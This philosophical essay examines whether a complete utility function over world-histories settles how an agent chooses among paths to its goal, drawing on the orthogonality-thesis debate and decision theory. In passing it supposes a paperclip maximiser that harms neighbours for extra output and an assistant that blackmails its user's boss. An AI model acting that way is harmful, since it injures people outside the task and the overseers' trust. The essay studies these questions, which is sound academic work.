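# Does a complete utility function over world-histories show that choosing a path to a goal needs no further value judgement?

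## The objection that a goal does not choose its own path

The orthogonality thesis is the claim, in the philosophy of artificial intelligence, that an agent's intelligence and its goals can vary independently, so that a very capable agent might pursue something admirable or something pointless. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) drew intelligence and final goals as the two axes of a graph and claimed that nearly every point on it represents an agent that could in principle exist. A final goal is one an agent pursues for its own sake rather than as a means to something else. One of his examples is an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay. Another, an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible, has become the standard example in the debate.

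The word "nearly" allows for some odd exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom's claim is also only about what is possible, not about how easily engineers could give a superintelligent machine whatever goal they liked.

Bostrom's argument depends heavily on how he defines "intelligence". He means skill at prediction, planning and means-end reasoning, and does not include wisdom about which ends are worth having. He illustrates this with the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain in the ordinary way, except that he is wholly indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. The man would accept agony next Tuesday to avoid a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still plan superbly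 and so count as intelligent in Bostrom's sense.

Some critics attack Bostrom's narrow definition of intelligence. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the orthogonality thesis for means-ends skill but doubt it for human-like general intelligence, which includes the ability to reflect on one's goals, especially when they conflict. The bolder objection considered here is that even under Bostrom's definition, means-ends reasoning draws on values that the goal does not supply.

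The objection applies most naturally to a passage in Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an encyclopedia-style article by the AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, which distinguishes a weak and a strong form of the thesis. In the weak form, if an agent could work out how to achieve a goal, then there is a possible agent that pursues it. In the strong form, that agent need not be twisted or inefficient in any way, and its only difficulty is working out how to get what it wants. Neither form covers goals that contradict themselves, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd.

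Yudkowsky asks the reader to imagine aliens who pay a million dollars for every paperclip. People would have no special trouble thinking about how to earn the money. They would ask how many paperclips a policy would produce, and how to find a policy that produces a great many. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could ask the same two questions, and both are questions of fact. The objection denies Yudkowsky's conclusion that a paperclip maximiser can therefore get from its goal to its plan without ever asking whether one thing is better than another, or whether a plan is justified.

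### Histories, paths and rankings

A *world-history* is a complete course of events, including how each result came about. Two histories can both end with a million paperclips and still differ, because in one of them the paperclip factory poisoned a river. A *path* is a course of action open to the agent. Since agents seldom know exactly what their actions will cause, a path usually leads to a set of possible histories, each with some probability.

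A *utility function* is a rule that gives each history a number. In classical decision theory, as Müller and Cannon explain, a rational agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results and takes the option with the highest total. Written out for a path *a* and histories *h*, the expected utility is

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*h* | *a*) × u(*h*).

A path with an even chance of 10 or 0 therefore scores 5, and loses to a path that yields 6 for certain.

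Preferences are *complete* when, for any two options, the agent either ranks one above the other or ranks them as exactly equal. An agent with a utility function over all histories has complete preferences, because the function gives every history a number, and any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. People often seem to lack complete preferences. Someone may have no preference between two options because they rank them as equally good, or because they have no ranking of the two at all.

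Suppose a woman is choosing between a house near her parents and a house by the sea, and doesn't think either is better. The seller of the seaside house then takes £100 off the price. If she had judged the two houses exactly equal, she should now prefer the seaside house, because it is better than it was at its old price, when it was as good as the other one. Any small improvement breaks a tie of this kind, which is called *indifference*. More likely the £100 changes nothing and she is as torn as before. In that case the houses were *incomparable* rather than equal, and decision theorists say she has a *preferential gap* between them.

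This small-improvement test has limits. It assumes that whatever beats one of two equal options also beats the other. It can also mistake uncertainty for incomparability, since the woman may have a firm ranking that she has not yet worked out. And if the discount does decide the matter, that proves little, because a large enough improvement will settle a choice even between incomparable options. Still, the test shows why "no preference" is too crude a description. An agent facing an exact tie can toss a coin and lose nothing by its own standards. When the options are incomparable, it is less obvious that a coin toss is enough, and some further judgement may seem necessary.

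### The objection in steps

"Path-choice objection" is only a label. No single author owns the argument, and the writers discussed below each defend a part of it. Set out in full it goes like this:

1. A final goal leaves several paths open.
2. Those paths differ in risk, cost and side effects.
3. Choosing among them takes a value judgement.
4. So an intelligent agent needs values beyond its final goal.

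In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2019) describes an AI whose goal is to maintain the water level behind a dam. It might open the gates and flood a town, release the water slowly at some risk of missing the target, or have a new spillway dug at great expense. If all three keep the level where it should be, the words "maintain the water level" do not rank them.

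Premise 1 is strongest for goals like this, which a path either meets or fails to meet. (The philosopher Steve Petersen argues more generally that goals are underspecified.) "Make as many paperclips as possible" leaves much less open, because a path that makes more paperclips meets the goal better. Decision theorists can reply that both kinds of verbal goal can be replaced with a complete utility function over world-histories, which takes flooded towns into account and gives every path a score. The main question from here on is whether that reply removes the value judgement or only moves it to the moment when somebody writes the function.

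Before that, "value judgement" needs sorting out, because the phrase has at least three meanings and the argument can slide between them.

"Value judgement" can mean any ranking of options, a ranking that the final goal does not settle, or a moral judgement about what is right or what we owe to others. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) uses "values" in the first, broadest sense, defining them as systematic preferences. Ordinary usage does not separate these meanings, and neither do some scholarly definitions. *The Meaning of Ethical Neutrality in Sociology and Economics* (Weber, 1917) defines value judgements as practical evaluations of things as satisfactory or unsatisfactory, which covers both moral verdicts and everyday complaints.

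If any ranking counts as a value judgement, premise 3 is true but does not support the conclusion in step 4, which needs a ranking that the final goal does not settle. A satnav, for example, ranks routes by travel time, but this requires no value beyond getting the driver there quickly. If only rankings that the goal does not settle count as value judgements, premise 3 becomes a substantial claim. Defending it requires showing that options remain unranked even after the agent has taken account of everything its goal makes relevant. Exact ties are not enough, because the agent can break them by tossing a coin.

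Moral judgement matters only if the objector also wants to conclude that intelligent agents will be decent. Steps 1 to 4 do not establish that conclusion, and they do not contradict Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. Even if every paperclip maximiser needed an extra value to choose among factories, that value could be a preference for blue ones, and the agent would still combine great intelligence with a pointless goal. To refute the thesis, the objector has to add that intelligence restricts *which* extra values an agent can have, enough to rule out some final goals.

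A different argument, often made alongside this one, is that there are moral truths, that a superintelligence would know them, and that anyone who grasps a moral truth is motivated to act on it. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, replies that even philosophers who accept the last step in its strong form are making a claim about what counts as a sincere moral judgement. If a machine said "killing is wrong" and went on killing, they would deny that it meant what it said, but the killing would continue. Whether or not this reply succeeds, it does not affect the path-choice objection, which does not depend on moral truths or dispute the final goal. The objection concerns only how an agent gets from the goal to an action.

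### Where the extra values might come from

The best-known case for premise 2, and for part of premise 3, comes from Weber (1904) and is not about machines. In *Objectivity in Social Science and Social Policy*, he set out what a social science journal could and could not tell its readers about policy. He argued that scientists can determine which means suit an end, how likely those means are to work, and what else they will bring about. Scientists can therefore work out what attaining the end will "cost" in the loss of other values, and Weber thought almost every end involves some such loss. But science cannot settle whether the end is worth the loss. The person who acts must decide that by weighing the values involved according to conscience and a personal view of the world. Doing nothing does not avoid this judgement, since inaction also favours some values over others.

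Weber went on to warn that even when everybody seems to agree on the goal, as with poor relief and factory inspection, it is very often a mistake to treat disputes over the means as purely technical. This describes public policy well and comes close to the objection. But his reasoning starts from a person who already cares about several things. Pursuing an end can mean sacrificing *other* values, and an agent with a single final goal has no others to sacrifice. If poisoning the river makes more paperclips, the maximiser loses nothing it values. Weber shows that people with many values cannot leave the choice of means to technicians, but he gives no reason to think that every intelligent agent must have many values. His insistence that knowledge never supplies the final weighing also fits fairly well with Bostrom's two axes.

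Pinker tries to close that gap by arguing that choosing the action that best satisfies conflicting goals "is intelligence," not an extra that engineers might forget to install. He thinks the scenarios of flooded towns and runaway paperclip factories are self-refuting, because they require an AI brilliant enough to transmute the elements but stupid enough to wreak havoc through elementary misunderstandings.

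Pinker is right about engineering, in that a dam controller that handled one variable and ignored the rest would be badly designed. Yet a few pages earlier he writes that goals are "extraneous to the intelligence", and that being smart is different from wanting something. Together, the two remarks support less than he wants. If an agent has several goals, and something outside its intelligence has fixed how much each one counts, then finding the best compromise is ordinary means-ends skill, and the only value judgement involved is a ranking. If nothing has fixed those weights, intelligence as Pinker describes it cannot supply them. And an agent that has no goal concerning the town has no conflict to resolve, even if it understands perfectly well that its makers would have wanted the town kept dry.

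The objection is stronger when the paths involve risk. In one version, from online discussion of the Arbital article, a goal immediately makes the things that help achieve it more valuable than others, but a paperclip maximiser must still decide whether to take a gamble that might multiply production enormously or end it for good. Suppose the safe plan yields a million paperclips, and the gamble yields three million or none, with equal chances. An agent that maximises the expected number will gamble, since the average is a million and a half, but one that wants above all to avoid ending up with nothing will refuse. Both could truthfully describe their goal as making as many paperclips as possible, so that description does not determine which path to take.

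Patience raises the same problem. An agent that has to see steady progress cannot spend a thousand years on physics first, even if it can calculate that this would lead to more paperclips in the end.

So a goal stated in a sentence can leave real choices open, and two agents with the same stated goal would differ over them. It is much less clear why settling these choices should count as *moral* reasoning, as it does in this version of the argument. A rule about risk is part of a full account of what the agent is after, and that rule determines whether the agent takes the gamble. The argument also allows the final goal itself to remain an axiom that the agent never has to rank or justify. Since Bostrom's thesis is about final goals, the argument then does very little to weaken it.

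Dividing complicated work into parts might be a third source of extra values. In *Intelligence Entails Ethics*, Alessandro Morari (2026) argues that no system could manage anything on the scale of a planet in full detail, so it would have to break its master goal into smaller ones. Each division ignores some of the connections between the parts, since keeping them all would simplify nothing. Those connections still operate in the world, and they cause conflicts between the subgoals. Morari compares this to a firm that divides "maximise profit" into lower costs for operations, higher quality for the product team and a bigger market for sales, which brings the departments into conflict. He holds that the system needs some way to adjudicate such conflicts, and that this is functionally equivalent to ethics. He concludes that a sufficiently complex agent cannot have a single goal, and that the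 paperclip maximiser is a contradiction.

The account of why departments fight is persuasive, but the firm could end the fight simply by asking which proposal makes more money. Conflict between subgoals does not create a second final goal while the firm can still use the first to decide. Morari could answer that often nobody can work out which proposal makes more money, and that this was the reason for dividing the work in the first place. Managers then fall back on bargaining and rules of thumb. That answer has some force, and it would support the objection by identifying a choice that the final goal does not settle in practice, at least for agents with limited computing power. It would still be a stretch to call the result ethics, because a rule for dividing a budget between a smelter and a wire mill need not include any concern for the people who live downstream.

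Morari argues separately for such concern, on the grounds that an intelligent system will understand that it depends on its surroundings and will therefore preserve them. But he describes this as accurate self-interested reasoning, not altruism. His list of steps that still need formal work also includes the claim that dividing a goal necessarily produces competing subgoals.

Heylighen, of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, goes furthest, arguing that an agent without values of its own could not be intelligent. In living things, he says, knowledge and values evolved together. When an animal tastes a bitter, poisonous berry, the taste is both information about the berry and a judgement that it is bad, and the animal spits it out before the poison can kill it. Such values filter for relevance by picking out the few features of a situation that deserve thought.

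His case for the necessity of filters is arithmetical. With about 30 possible moves at each turn and about 60 turns in a game, chess allows 30⁶⁰ sequences of play, or roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible forms. An agent that tried to score every path by its utility function would never get around to acting. Large language models avoid the problem, on his account, because they learn from human writing which continuations are plausible, and take in human values along with human knowledge. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to them. (The AI researcher Jessica Taylor's "obliqueness thesis", on which agents do not divide cleanly into beliefs and values, is a relative of this view.)

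Heylighen's argument is of the right kind. Dung says that to undermine the orthogonality thesis, one has to show that an agent must have specific final goals in order to have or learn certain abilities. The other arguments hardly attempt this, but Heylighen's goes some way towards it. However, the arithmetic shows only that an agent needs *some* filter, and chess is an awkward example of a filter that is independent of the goal. Chess programs avoid examining 10⁸⁸ sequences by estimating how promising a position is and following up the promising ones, and those estimates serve only winning. Müller and Cannon are willing to call AlphaZero, which plays board games, superintelligent within its domain. Heylighen's answer is that such shortcuts depend on the particular problem and do not obviously carry over to the open world, where an agent has to judge relevance afresh in each context. That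 may well be so, and no chess program can show otherwise, but it still would not follow that the filter has to contain anything humane.

Heylighen's claim about language models covers only one family of systems, so it cannot refute the thesis, which Arbital states as a claim that at least one suitable agent exists somewhere in the whole space of designs. He is also not entirely confident that the values these systems absorb will lead them to choose acceptable paths. He says that a language model asked to plan a paperclip factory would never propose people as raw material, but he also imagines an assistant that tries to save its user's job by digging up evidence to blackmail the boss, and he wants guardrails against this. He does identify a step that the simple picture of a utility maximiser leaves out. An agent that cannot score every path must first narrow the options some other way, and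 however it does so will favour some histories over others before it calculates any utilities.

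## How a utility function over world-histories chooses a path

Stuart Armstrong, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave the most sweeping version of the decision theorists' reply. In an online draft of *General purpose intelligence*, a defence of the orthogonality thesis, he wrote that, practical limits aside, one can treat any goal as maximising some utility function. He thought this held even for goals that don't look like quantities, such as living by strict moral rules. If a utility function assigns 1 to every history in which a person always makes the correct decision and 0 to all the others, a maximiser of expected utility will try to keep the rules.

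The translation is a little crude, because once the agent breaks a rule, every history still possible scores 0, and the agent then has no reason to keep any rule. A function that subtracted a point for each breach would avoid this but describe a different agent. Still, both functions exist, which is all Armstrong's argument requires.

If he is right, the path-choice objection starts from too thin a description of the goal. The words "maintain the water level" leave Pinker's three ways of managing a dam unranked. A utility function over world-histories assigns a number to each history in which the town floods, each in which the engineers miss the target, and each in which somebody pays for a new spillway. Writing π for a path, the agent can then follow one instruction:

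choose the π with the highest Σₕ P(*h* | π) · U(*h*).

This is the ordinary expected-utility rule. The probabilities are predictions, the utilities come from the function, and the rest is arithmetic. A path here can be a plan with branches, such as "buy steel from the nearest mill, and if the price doubles, switch to scrap", so the formula also covers decisions that arise halfway. The objector wanted to know what chooses among the paths once the goal is fixed. On this account the goal does, because the goal is U. (Carrying out the sum for a real world is another matter.)

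### End states and histories

The reply depends on U applying to whole histories. Suppose it applied only to final states, and that two factories each leave the world with 109 paperclips, but one made its neighbours ill for a year and they have since recovered. If the two final states are identical, any function of the final state must give them the same number, so an agent using such a function has no reason to prefer the cleaner factory. The same is true of any two means that lead to the same final state.

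A utility function over end states can account for some risks and side effects. The chance of ending up with no paperclips affects expected utility, and so does a river that is still poisoned at the end. The function leaves out harm that is gone by the end and danger that never causes harm, such as running the furnace for a year with its safety valve wired shut and having no accident. One could define the end state to include a full record of everything that happened, but the function would then be a function over histories.

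Reinforcement learning usually uses something between a utility function over end states and one over whole world-histories. The agent gets a numerical reward at each step and learns to make the total as large as possible. In the standard set-up the reward is *Markov*, meaning it depends on the current state and action (and perhaps the next state) but not on what came earlier. A Markov reward can penalise harm as it happens, which a function over end states cannot do.

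In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied tasks defined by an ordering of whole trajectories, or sequences of states and actions, so that a task could include how the agent reaches its goal. One of their examples is to reach the goal safely in less than thirty steps, or else just get to a subgoal in less than twenty. They proved that for some orderings, no Markov reward gives totals that rank the trajectories correctly.

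A related example of theirs shows why. An agent has two options in each of two situations, and its designer will accept any policy except taking the second option both times. For instance, a delivery driver may cut one corner but not two. If the rewards make all the acceptable policies tie for best, then cutting either corner alone loses no reward, so cutting both loses none either. The designer can make two cuts the worst policy by giving slightly less reward for each cut corner, but then the acceptable policies no longer tie, and the driver has a reason never to cut a corner. A utility function over histories avoids this problem because it can assign 0 to the history with two cut corners and 1 to the rest.

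A utility function over histories of outward events also can't express some preferences. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) discusses another example from Abel and colleagues, in which the designer cares what the agent would do in a place it never reaches. Two policies that differ only there produce the same sequence of events, so neither a reward nor a utility function over those sequences can distinguish them. Someone may want an official who *would have* refused a bribe, even if nobody ever offers one. To capture that preference, the histories would have to include the official's character as well as outward events.

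A utility function can be defined over the agent's own history rather than the world's. In the formal framework of *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), an agent sends an action to its environment at each time step and receives an observation. A history is the list of those actions and observations, and the utility function assigns each history a number between 0 and 1. If the river is out of range of the agent's sensors, a clean river and a poisoned one can produce the same history and so the same utility. According to Arbital, AIXI-tl, a computable relative of the theoretical ideal agent AIXI, has this limitation. Its goals can only be direct functions of its sensory data, and it would be hard to rework it to pursue the existence of large diamonds. A utility function over *world*-histories is therefore a demanding requirement, and some agent designs can't accommodate one.

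### Three routes to paperclips

Suppose an agent with a complete utility function over world-histories is choosing among three routes. Route A makes 100 paperclips for certain. Route B makes 120 with probability 0.9, and otherwise none. Route C makes 109 for certain but does 5 units of harm to the neighbours.

If U is the number of paperclips, A scores 100, B scores 0.9 × 120 = 108, and C scores 109. The agent chooses C, and the calculation does not include the harm.

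Now let U be the number of paperclips minus λ times the harm. Here λ is the number of paperclips that offsets one unit of harm, and whoever writes the function has to supply it. C now scores 109 − 5λ, while B harms nobody and still scores 108. If λ exceeds 0.2, the agent chooses B.

If U instead ignores harm and equals the square root of the number of paperclips, each extra paperclip adds a little less than the one before. A scores 10 and B scores 0.9 × √120, or about 9.86, so an agent with this function prefers A to B, although B makes eight more paperclips on average. C still comes first, at about 10.44, but a small penalty for harm would put A ahead.

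| Utility function | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clips | 100 | 108 | 109 | C |
| clips − harm (λ = 1) | 100 | 108 | 104 | B |
| √clips | 10 | 9.86 | 10.44 | C |
| √clips − 0.1 × harm | 10 | 9.86 | 9.94 | A |

Each of these functions settles the choice of route by itself, and every route wins under at least one of them. But the phrase "make paperclips" doesn't determine which function in the table to use. It fits "clips" and "√clips" equally well, since both make more paperclips better and give weight to nothing else. The two functions with a harm term arguably describe a different goal, because they value something besides paperclips.

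These two functions also show why an agent needs preferences over gambles as well as a ranking of the histories from best to worst. Both functions put 120 paperclips above 109, 109 above 100, and 100 above none, yet an agent with the first takes B over A, and an agent with the second takes A over B. The ranking does not determine the choice between A and B because B is a gamble between a history better than the one A leads to and a history much worse, and a ranking does not show *how much* better or worse they are.

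We can find those preferences by asking each agent what chance of 120 paperclips, with nothing otherwise, would be exactly as good as 100 for certain. An agent that counts paperclips would answer 100/120, or about 0.83, while an agent with the square-root function would answer about 0.91. Route B offers a 0.9 chance, so the first agent prefers it and the second prefers the certain 100. If we assign utility 0 to no paperclips and utility 1 to 120, each agent's answer is also its utility for 100 paperclips. The choice of 0 and 1 is only a convention, because multiplying U by a positive number or adding a constant to it never changes which path ranks highest.

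For the same reason, naming the best outcome is not enough. Abel and colleagues describe a small grid with a goal square and a fire. "Reach the goal as quickly as possible" identifies the best behaviour, but it does not distinguish an agent that walks into the fire from one that never leaves the starting square. An agent that is certain to succeed can ignore this difference, but one that might fail has to take it into account, because its expected utility includes the utility of each way of failing, weighted by its probability.

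A utility function can cover an agent's patience much as it covers its attitude to risk. *Model-based Utility Functions* includes a discount function, which sets how much utility counts at each later time. The weights must have a finite total. Suppose an agent can have 100 paperclips now or 200 in ten years. If the weight falls by 10 per cent a year, the 200 are worth about 70 now, and the agent will not wait. If it falls by 5 per cent a year, they are worth about 120, and the agent will wait. An agent that will not spend a thousand years on physics before making its first paperclip is heavily discounting the future, and that discount rate can come entirely from its utility function.

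### Ties

The function "clips" is complete even though it leaves out harm, because it assigns a number to every history. It ranks two histories with equally many paperclips as equal, however many neighbours fall ill in one of them. Most people would find this total indifference to harm appalling, but it is still a definite attitude.

The utility function can still leave ties between routes. If Route C made 108 paperclips, it would tie exactly with Route B. The agent could then choose by coin toss or alphabetical order, so the tie doesn't support premise 3 of the objection.

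The neighbours care a good deal about how the coin lands. They could ask the agent's builders for a tie-breaking rule that spares them, and the rule would never reduce the number of paperclips. An agent that always followed it would in effect have a second preference, ranked strictly below the first, but intelligence does not require an agent to have such a preference.

A complete utility function also doesn't have to be long, since "count the paperclips" covers every world-history in three words. Armstrong excludes from his version of the orthogonality thesis any goal so complicated that it cripples the agent, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to describe. That would surely exclude a table with a separate entry for each world-history.

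### What the reply claims

Armstrong's draft adds that any agent making a finite number of decisions can always be seen as maximising some utility function. This is true, but it supports the reply less than it seems to. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, drawing on the AI researcher Rohin Shah, explains that whatever an agent does, some utility function rates that history of behaviour above every other. Even a man who loses his keys and misses the last bus has maximised a function that ranks that evening highest. An observer can write the function down only after watching him, so he could not have used it to decide what to do.

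In the published *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong distinguishes a *prescriptive* utility function, which programmers give to an AI and the AI acts on, from a *descriptive* one, which is an abstract summary of preferences the agent has in some other form. The path-choice objection is about how an agent gets from its goal to an action, so a function reconstructed from the action cannot answer it. The agent must have the function, or the preferences it summarises, before it chooses.

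The published paper also replaces the sweeping remark with a more cautious one, that any *measurable* goal can be paired with a reward signal. The agent is rewarded for bringing about the states of the world specified in the goal. That is enough for Armstrong's purposes, but it supports the reply less strongly, because a reward for reaching certain states need not depend on how the agent reached them.

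Even with a prescriptive function, people who give this reply may mean that an agent with a complete utility function over world-histories is *possible*, or that intelligent agents *are* like this or will become so. They may also mean that a rational agent *must* be like this, so that anything less is a mistake by the agent's own standards.

The claim about actual agents is partly a prediction. Grace (2021) defends a moderate version of it in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. According to coherence arguments, roughly, an agent does best by maximising expected utility, whatever it cares about. Grace argues, against Shah, that these arguments reveal a pressure towards goal-directed behaviour, by which she means consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. But any behaviour fits some utility function over histories, so we can't predict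 what an agent will do just from the fact that it maximises one. We also need evidence about which functions real agents are likely to have.

The claim about rationality is stronger and easier to dispute. *There are no coherence theorems* disputes an argument that sufficiently advanced artificial agents will be representable as maximising expected utility, and denies that the theorems the argument relies on exist. If that criticism succeeds, an agent could leave some paths unranked without being irrational.

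The orthogonality thesis requires only the claim about possibility. One suitable agent is enough to support it, and Arbital states that not every design has to suit every goal. Armstrong likewise defends the claim that highly intelligent agents *can exist* with more or less any final goal. When he turns from theoretical agents to human-level AIs, he stops assuming utility functions, on the grounds that neural networks, genetic algorithms and human beings are not built around them. Showing that people have gaps in their preferences, or that no trained AI system has a complete utility function, would therefore not refute the thesis.

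Showing that an agent is possible takes more than writing down its formula. AIXI is the usual example of an agent that can pursue any goal, but no computer could run it. Armstrong tries to address this with a thought experiment in which an AIXI-like agent with unlimited resources and some goal G is given the task of designing an AI that could exist in our world and would accomplish G. The agent would design the most effective AI it could, and if it succeeded, then such an AI is possible. Armstrong says that anyone who denies this would have to believe that a society with a million years, vast resources and every incentive would still fail to build an efficient agent with goal G.

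The argument is good, but it assumes that an agent that *accomplishes* G also *has* G as its goal. The best design for a machine of limited size might have several other goals and accomplish G by pursuing them. Armstrong's informal definition closes this gap by counting an agent as having a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. A machine that ends up making ice cream in any circumstances therefore has ice cream among its goals. Likewise, an AI that reliably fills the world with paperclips has paperclips as a goal, even if it gets there through a jumble of lesser preferences and never consults a utility function. Armstrong's version of the thesis would then be true of such a machine even if the path-choice objector is right about how it chooses its paths.

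## Whether the function removes the value judgement or contains it

In the three-route example, an agent with a harm weight λ of 1 spares its neighbours, while an agent with a λ of 0.1 makes them ill for one more paperclip on average. Once the function includes λ, either agent only has to predict outcomes and do arithmetic. But whoever chose 1 rather than 0.1 made a value judgement about how many paperclips the neighbours' health is worth, and whoever chose √clips rather than clips made one about risk. The objector can say that the decision theorists still rely on a value judgement and have only changed who makes it and when.

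People who try to decide by formula run into the same difficulty. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, retells a story about the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, who couldn't make up his mind whether to leave Columbia University for Harvard. The philosopher Ernest Nagel suggested that he apply his own theories, and Raiffa, so the story goes, protested that this was serious. In fact Raiffa and his wife did apply them, scoring the two jobs on ten objectives and weighting the scores. Petersen makes up a smaller version with three:

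| | Research | Comfort | Culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard | 7 | 8 | 4 |
| Columbia | 5 | 6 | 9 |

If research, comfort and culture count equally, Columbia wins by 20 to 19. With weights of 5 for research, 3 for comfort and 2 for culture, Harvard wins by 67 to 61. With weights of 3, 3 and 4, Columbia wins by 69 to 61. Even if Raiffa agreed with every score in the table, he would still have to set the weights to know where to work.

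The decision theorist answers that the weights, such as λ and the attitude to risk, belong to the final goal. An agent that would give up one paperclip to spare its neighbours a unit of harm has a different final goal from an agent that would give up only a tenth of one. The orthogonality thesis allows either goal, and also allows a λ of zero. The agent need not have concluded that its λ is correct, just as it need not have concluded that paperclips are worth having, and nobody else needs to have chosen the number. For example, evolution left animals willing to accept a certain amount of danger for a certain amount of food without anyone weighing the two for them.

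This answer works for the agent. If a value judgement is a ranking that the final goal does not settle, an agent with λ in its goal has none left to make. But if someone wrote the function, they may have had to make a value judgement in writing it.

The objector may still feel a little cheated, because the reply gives the agent a goal that settles every choice by definition. It is then fair to ask how much such a goal may contain and whether anybody could write one down.

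### How finely to divide outcomes

A utility function over world-histories can fit much behaviour that at first seems to fit no utility function. In *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, the economist Amartya Sen (1997) argued that people's preferences may depend on the process of choosing, including who chooses. He distinguished *culmination outcomes*, which are end states, from *comprehensive outcomes*, which, like histories, include how the result came about.

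An earlier example of Sen's, which Mamou (2018) retells in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, shows how the distinction can be used. A guest chooses between two desserts, and her friend will eat the one she leaves. She takes a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but when offered the two apples, she politely takes the small one. No utility function over pieces of fruit can fit these choices, because the big apple would need a higher number than the orange, the orange a higher number than the small apple, and the small apple a higher number than the big one.

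A function over comprehensive outcomes can easily represent the guest's choices. "A small apple, having left my friend the big one" is a different outcome from "a small apple, when I could have had an orange", so the function can assign them different numbers. Her choices seemed confused because the first description of her options left out manners, which she cares about.

So far this helps the decision theorist, but the philosopher John Broome (1993), in *Can a Humean be moderate?*, worries that it helps too much. He criticises the view, which goes back to David Hume, that no preference is irrational by itself, not even preferring the destruction of the world to a scratch on one's finger. An *extreme* Humean holds only this, while a *moderate* Humean adds that some combinations of preferences are irrational. Moderates accept, for example, *transitivity*, the rule that anyone who prefers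 A to B and B to C must not prefer C to A. Somebody who thinks that final goals can be anything, but that a rational agent's preferences must fit a utility function, is a moderate Humean in Broome's sense.

Broome's example is a man called Maurice. Given a choice between Rome and staying at home, Maurice stays at home. Between Rome and mountaineering, he chooses Rome. Between mountaineering and staying at home, he goes mountaineering. That looks like a cycle, but Maurice has an explanation. Staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering would make him look like a coward, and staying at home when he could have gone to Rome would not. If we count these as two outcomes, his preferences run in a straight line:

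home (instead of Rome) > Rome > mountaineering > home (instead of mountaineering).

We can give the four outcomes the utilities 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the cycle has gone.

But anyone can construct such a function for any pattern of choices between pairs, however erratic, by labelling each outcome with the other option in its pair, then giving 1 to whatever the person takes and 0 to whatever the person leaves. These choices cannot form a cycle, because each outcome now belongs to only one pair. Philosophers call this relabelling *reindividuation*, and Filipović, in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, notes how often people use it to defend even transitivity against counterexamples. If it is always available, transitivity rules out no pattern of actual choices, and the moderate Humean's position is no different in practice from the extreme one.

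Broome sees two ways to stop this. One could say that two outcomes count as different only when they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them. Or one could allow every distinction, but require people to be indifferent between outcomes unless the difference between them justifies a preference. On either rule, Maurice needs a good enough reason for treating his two ways of staying at home differently. But both rules imply that a single preference can be irrational on its own, which Humeans deny. So Broome concludes that a moderate Humean must either become an extreme one or give up being a Humean.

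James Dreier (1996) tried to defend the moderate. As Mamou reports it, Dreier would let Maurice's own concerns determine how finely to divide his outcomes, by asking whether he cares that staying at home, on this occasion, means turning down the mountains. If he does care, the two ways of staying at home are different outcomes for him, and his preferences are consistent. If he had never noticed the cycle, or had noticed it and didn't mind, he is irrational. Transitivity then rules out some combinations of preferences without requiring anyone to call any single preference irrational.

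Dreier's test is whether Maurice would prefer staying at home, having turned down Rome, to going mountaineering. Nobody can offer him that choice, because if mountaineering is available, staying at home means turning down mountaineering. He has to consider it as a thought experiment.

Mamou objects that the test picks out the wrong people. He imagines Mauricette, who makes the same three choices as Maurice for different reasons. She loves skiing, so she prefers the mountains to home. She loves Rome even more, but if she goes there when she could have stayed at home, she gets homesick. Her choices seem as reasonable as Maurice's, yet she may well prefer skiing to staying at home whatever else was on offer, and then she fails Dreier's test. Her case counts against that test more than the idea behind it. Mauricette cares about the relation between Rome and home, so a Humean can instead distinguish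 going to Rome when she could have stayed at home from going when she couldn't. Mamou thinks it would be too demanding to require people to check every such comparison before they count as rational.

Mamou's own defence of the moderate is that decision theory starts from a description of the options and assumes it contains everything the agent cares about. If Maurice cares only about where he goes, the three-outcome description is complete and his preferences are irrational. If he also cares about looking like a coward, the four-outcome description is complete and his preferences are rational. He can't claim that both descriptions are complete. Deciding which one is right takes another theory, which Mamou thinks philosophers still have to develop, and he admits that Humeans might lose the argument there.

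The disagreement is sharpest over a well-known experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, which Mamou discusses. A disease will kill 600 people unless somebody acts. Offered a programme that will save 200 people and another with a one-in-three chance of saving all 600, people usually prefer the certain 200. Offered a programme under which 400 people will die and another with a one-in-three chance that nobody will, they usually prefer the gamble. The two pairs of programmes differ only in wording, so the choices are inconsistent only if people don't care about the difference between "200 will be saved" and "400 will die". If someone insisted that she did care about the wording, Dreier and Mamou would apparently have to accept her choices as consistent. Broome could say that the wording isn't worth caring about, but that is a judgement about what matters, and a utility function cannot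 supply it for someone who is still deciding which outcomes to put into the function.

None of this does much damage to the orthogonality thesis, which doesn't need rationality to rule anything out. If Broome pushes the defender into extreme Humeanism, every final goal is still available. If he persuades the defender that some preferences are irrational in themselves, Bostrom can give the same answer he gives about the man who doesn't mind pain on future Tuesdays, that someone irrational in that way may still be a superb planner. The argument weakens the stronger claim that any *rational* agent must have preferences that fit a utility function, because that claim demands very little of how an agent behaves unless something limits how outcomes can be divided.

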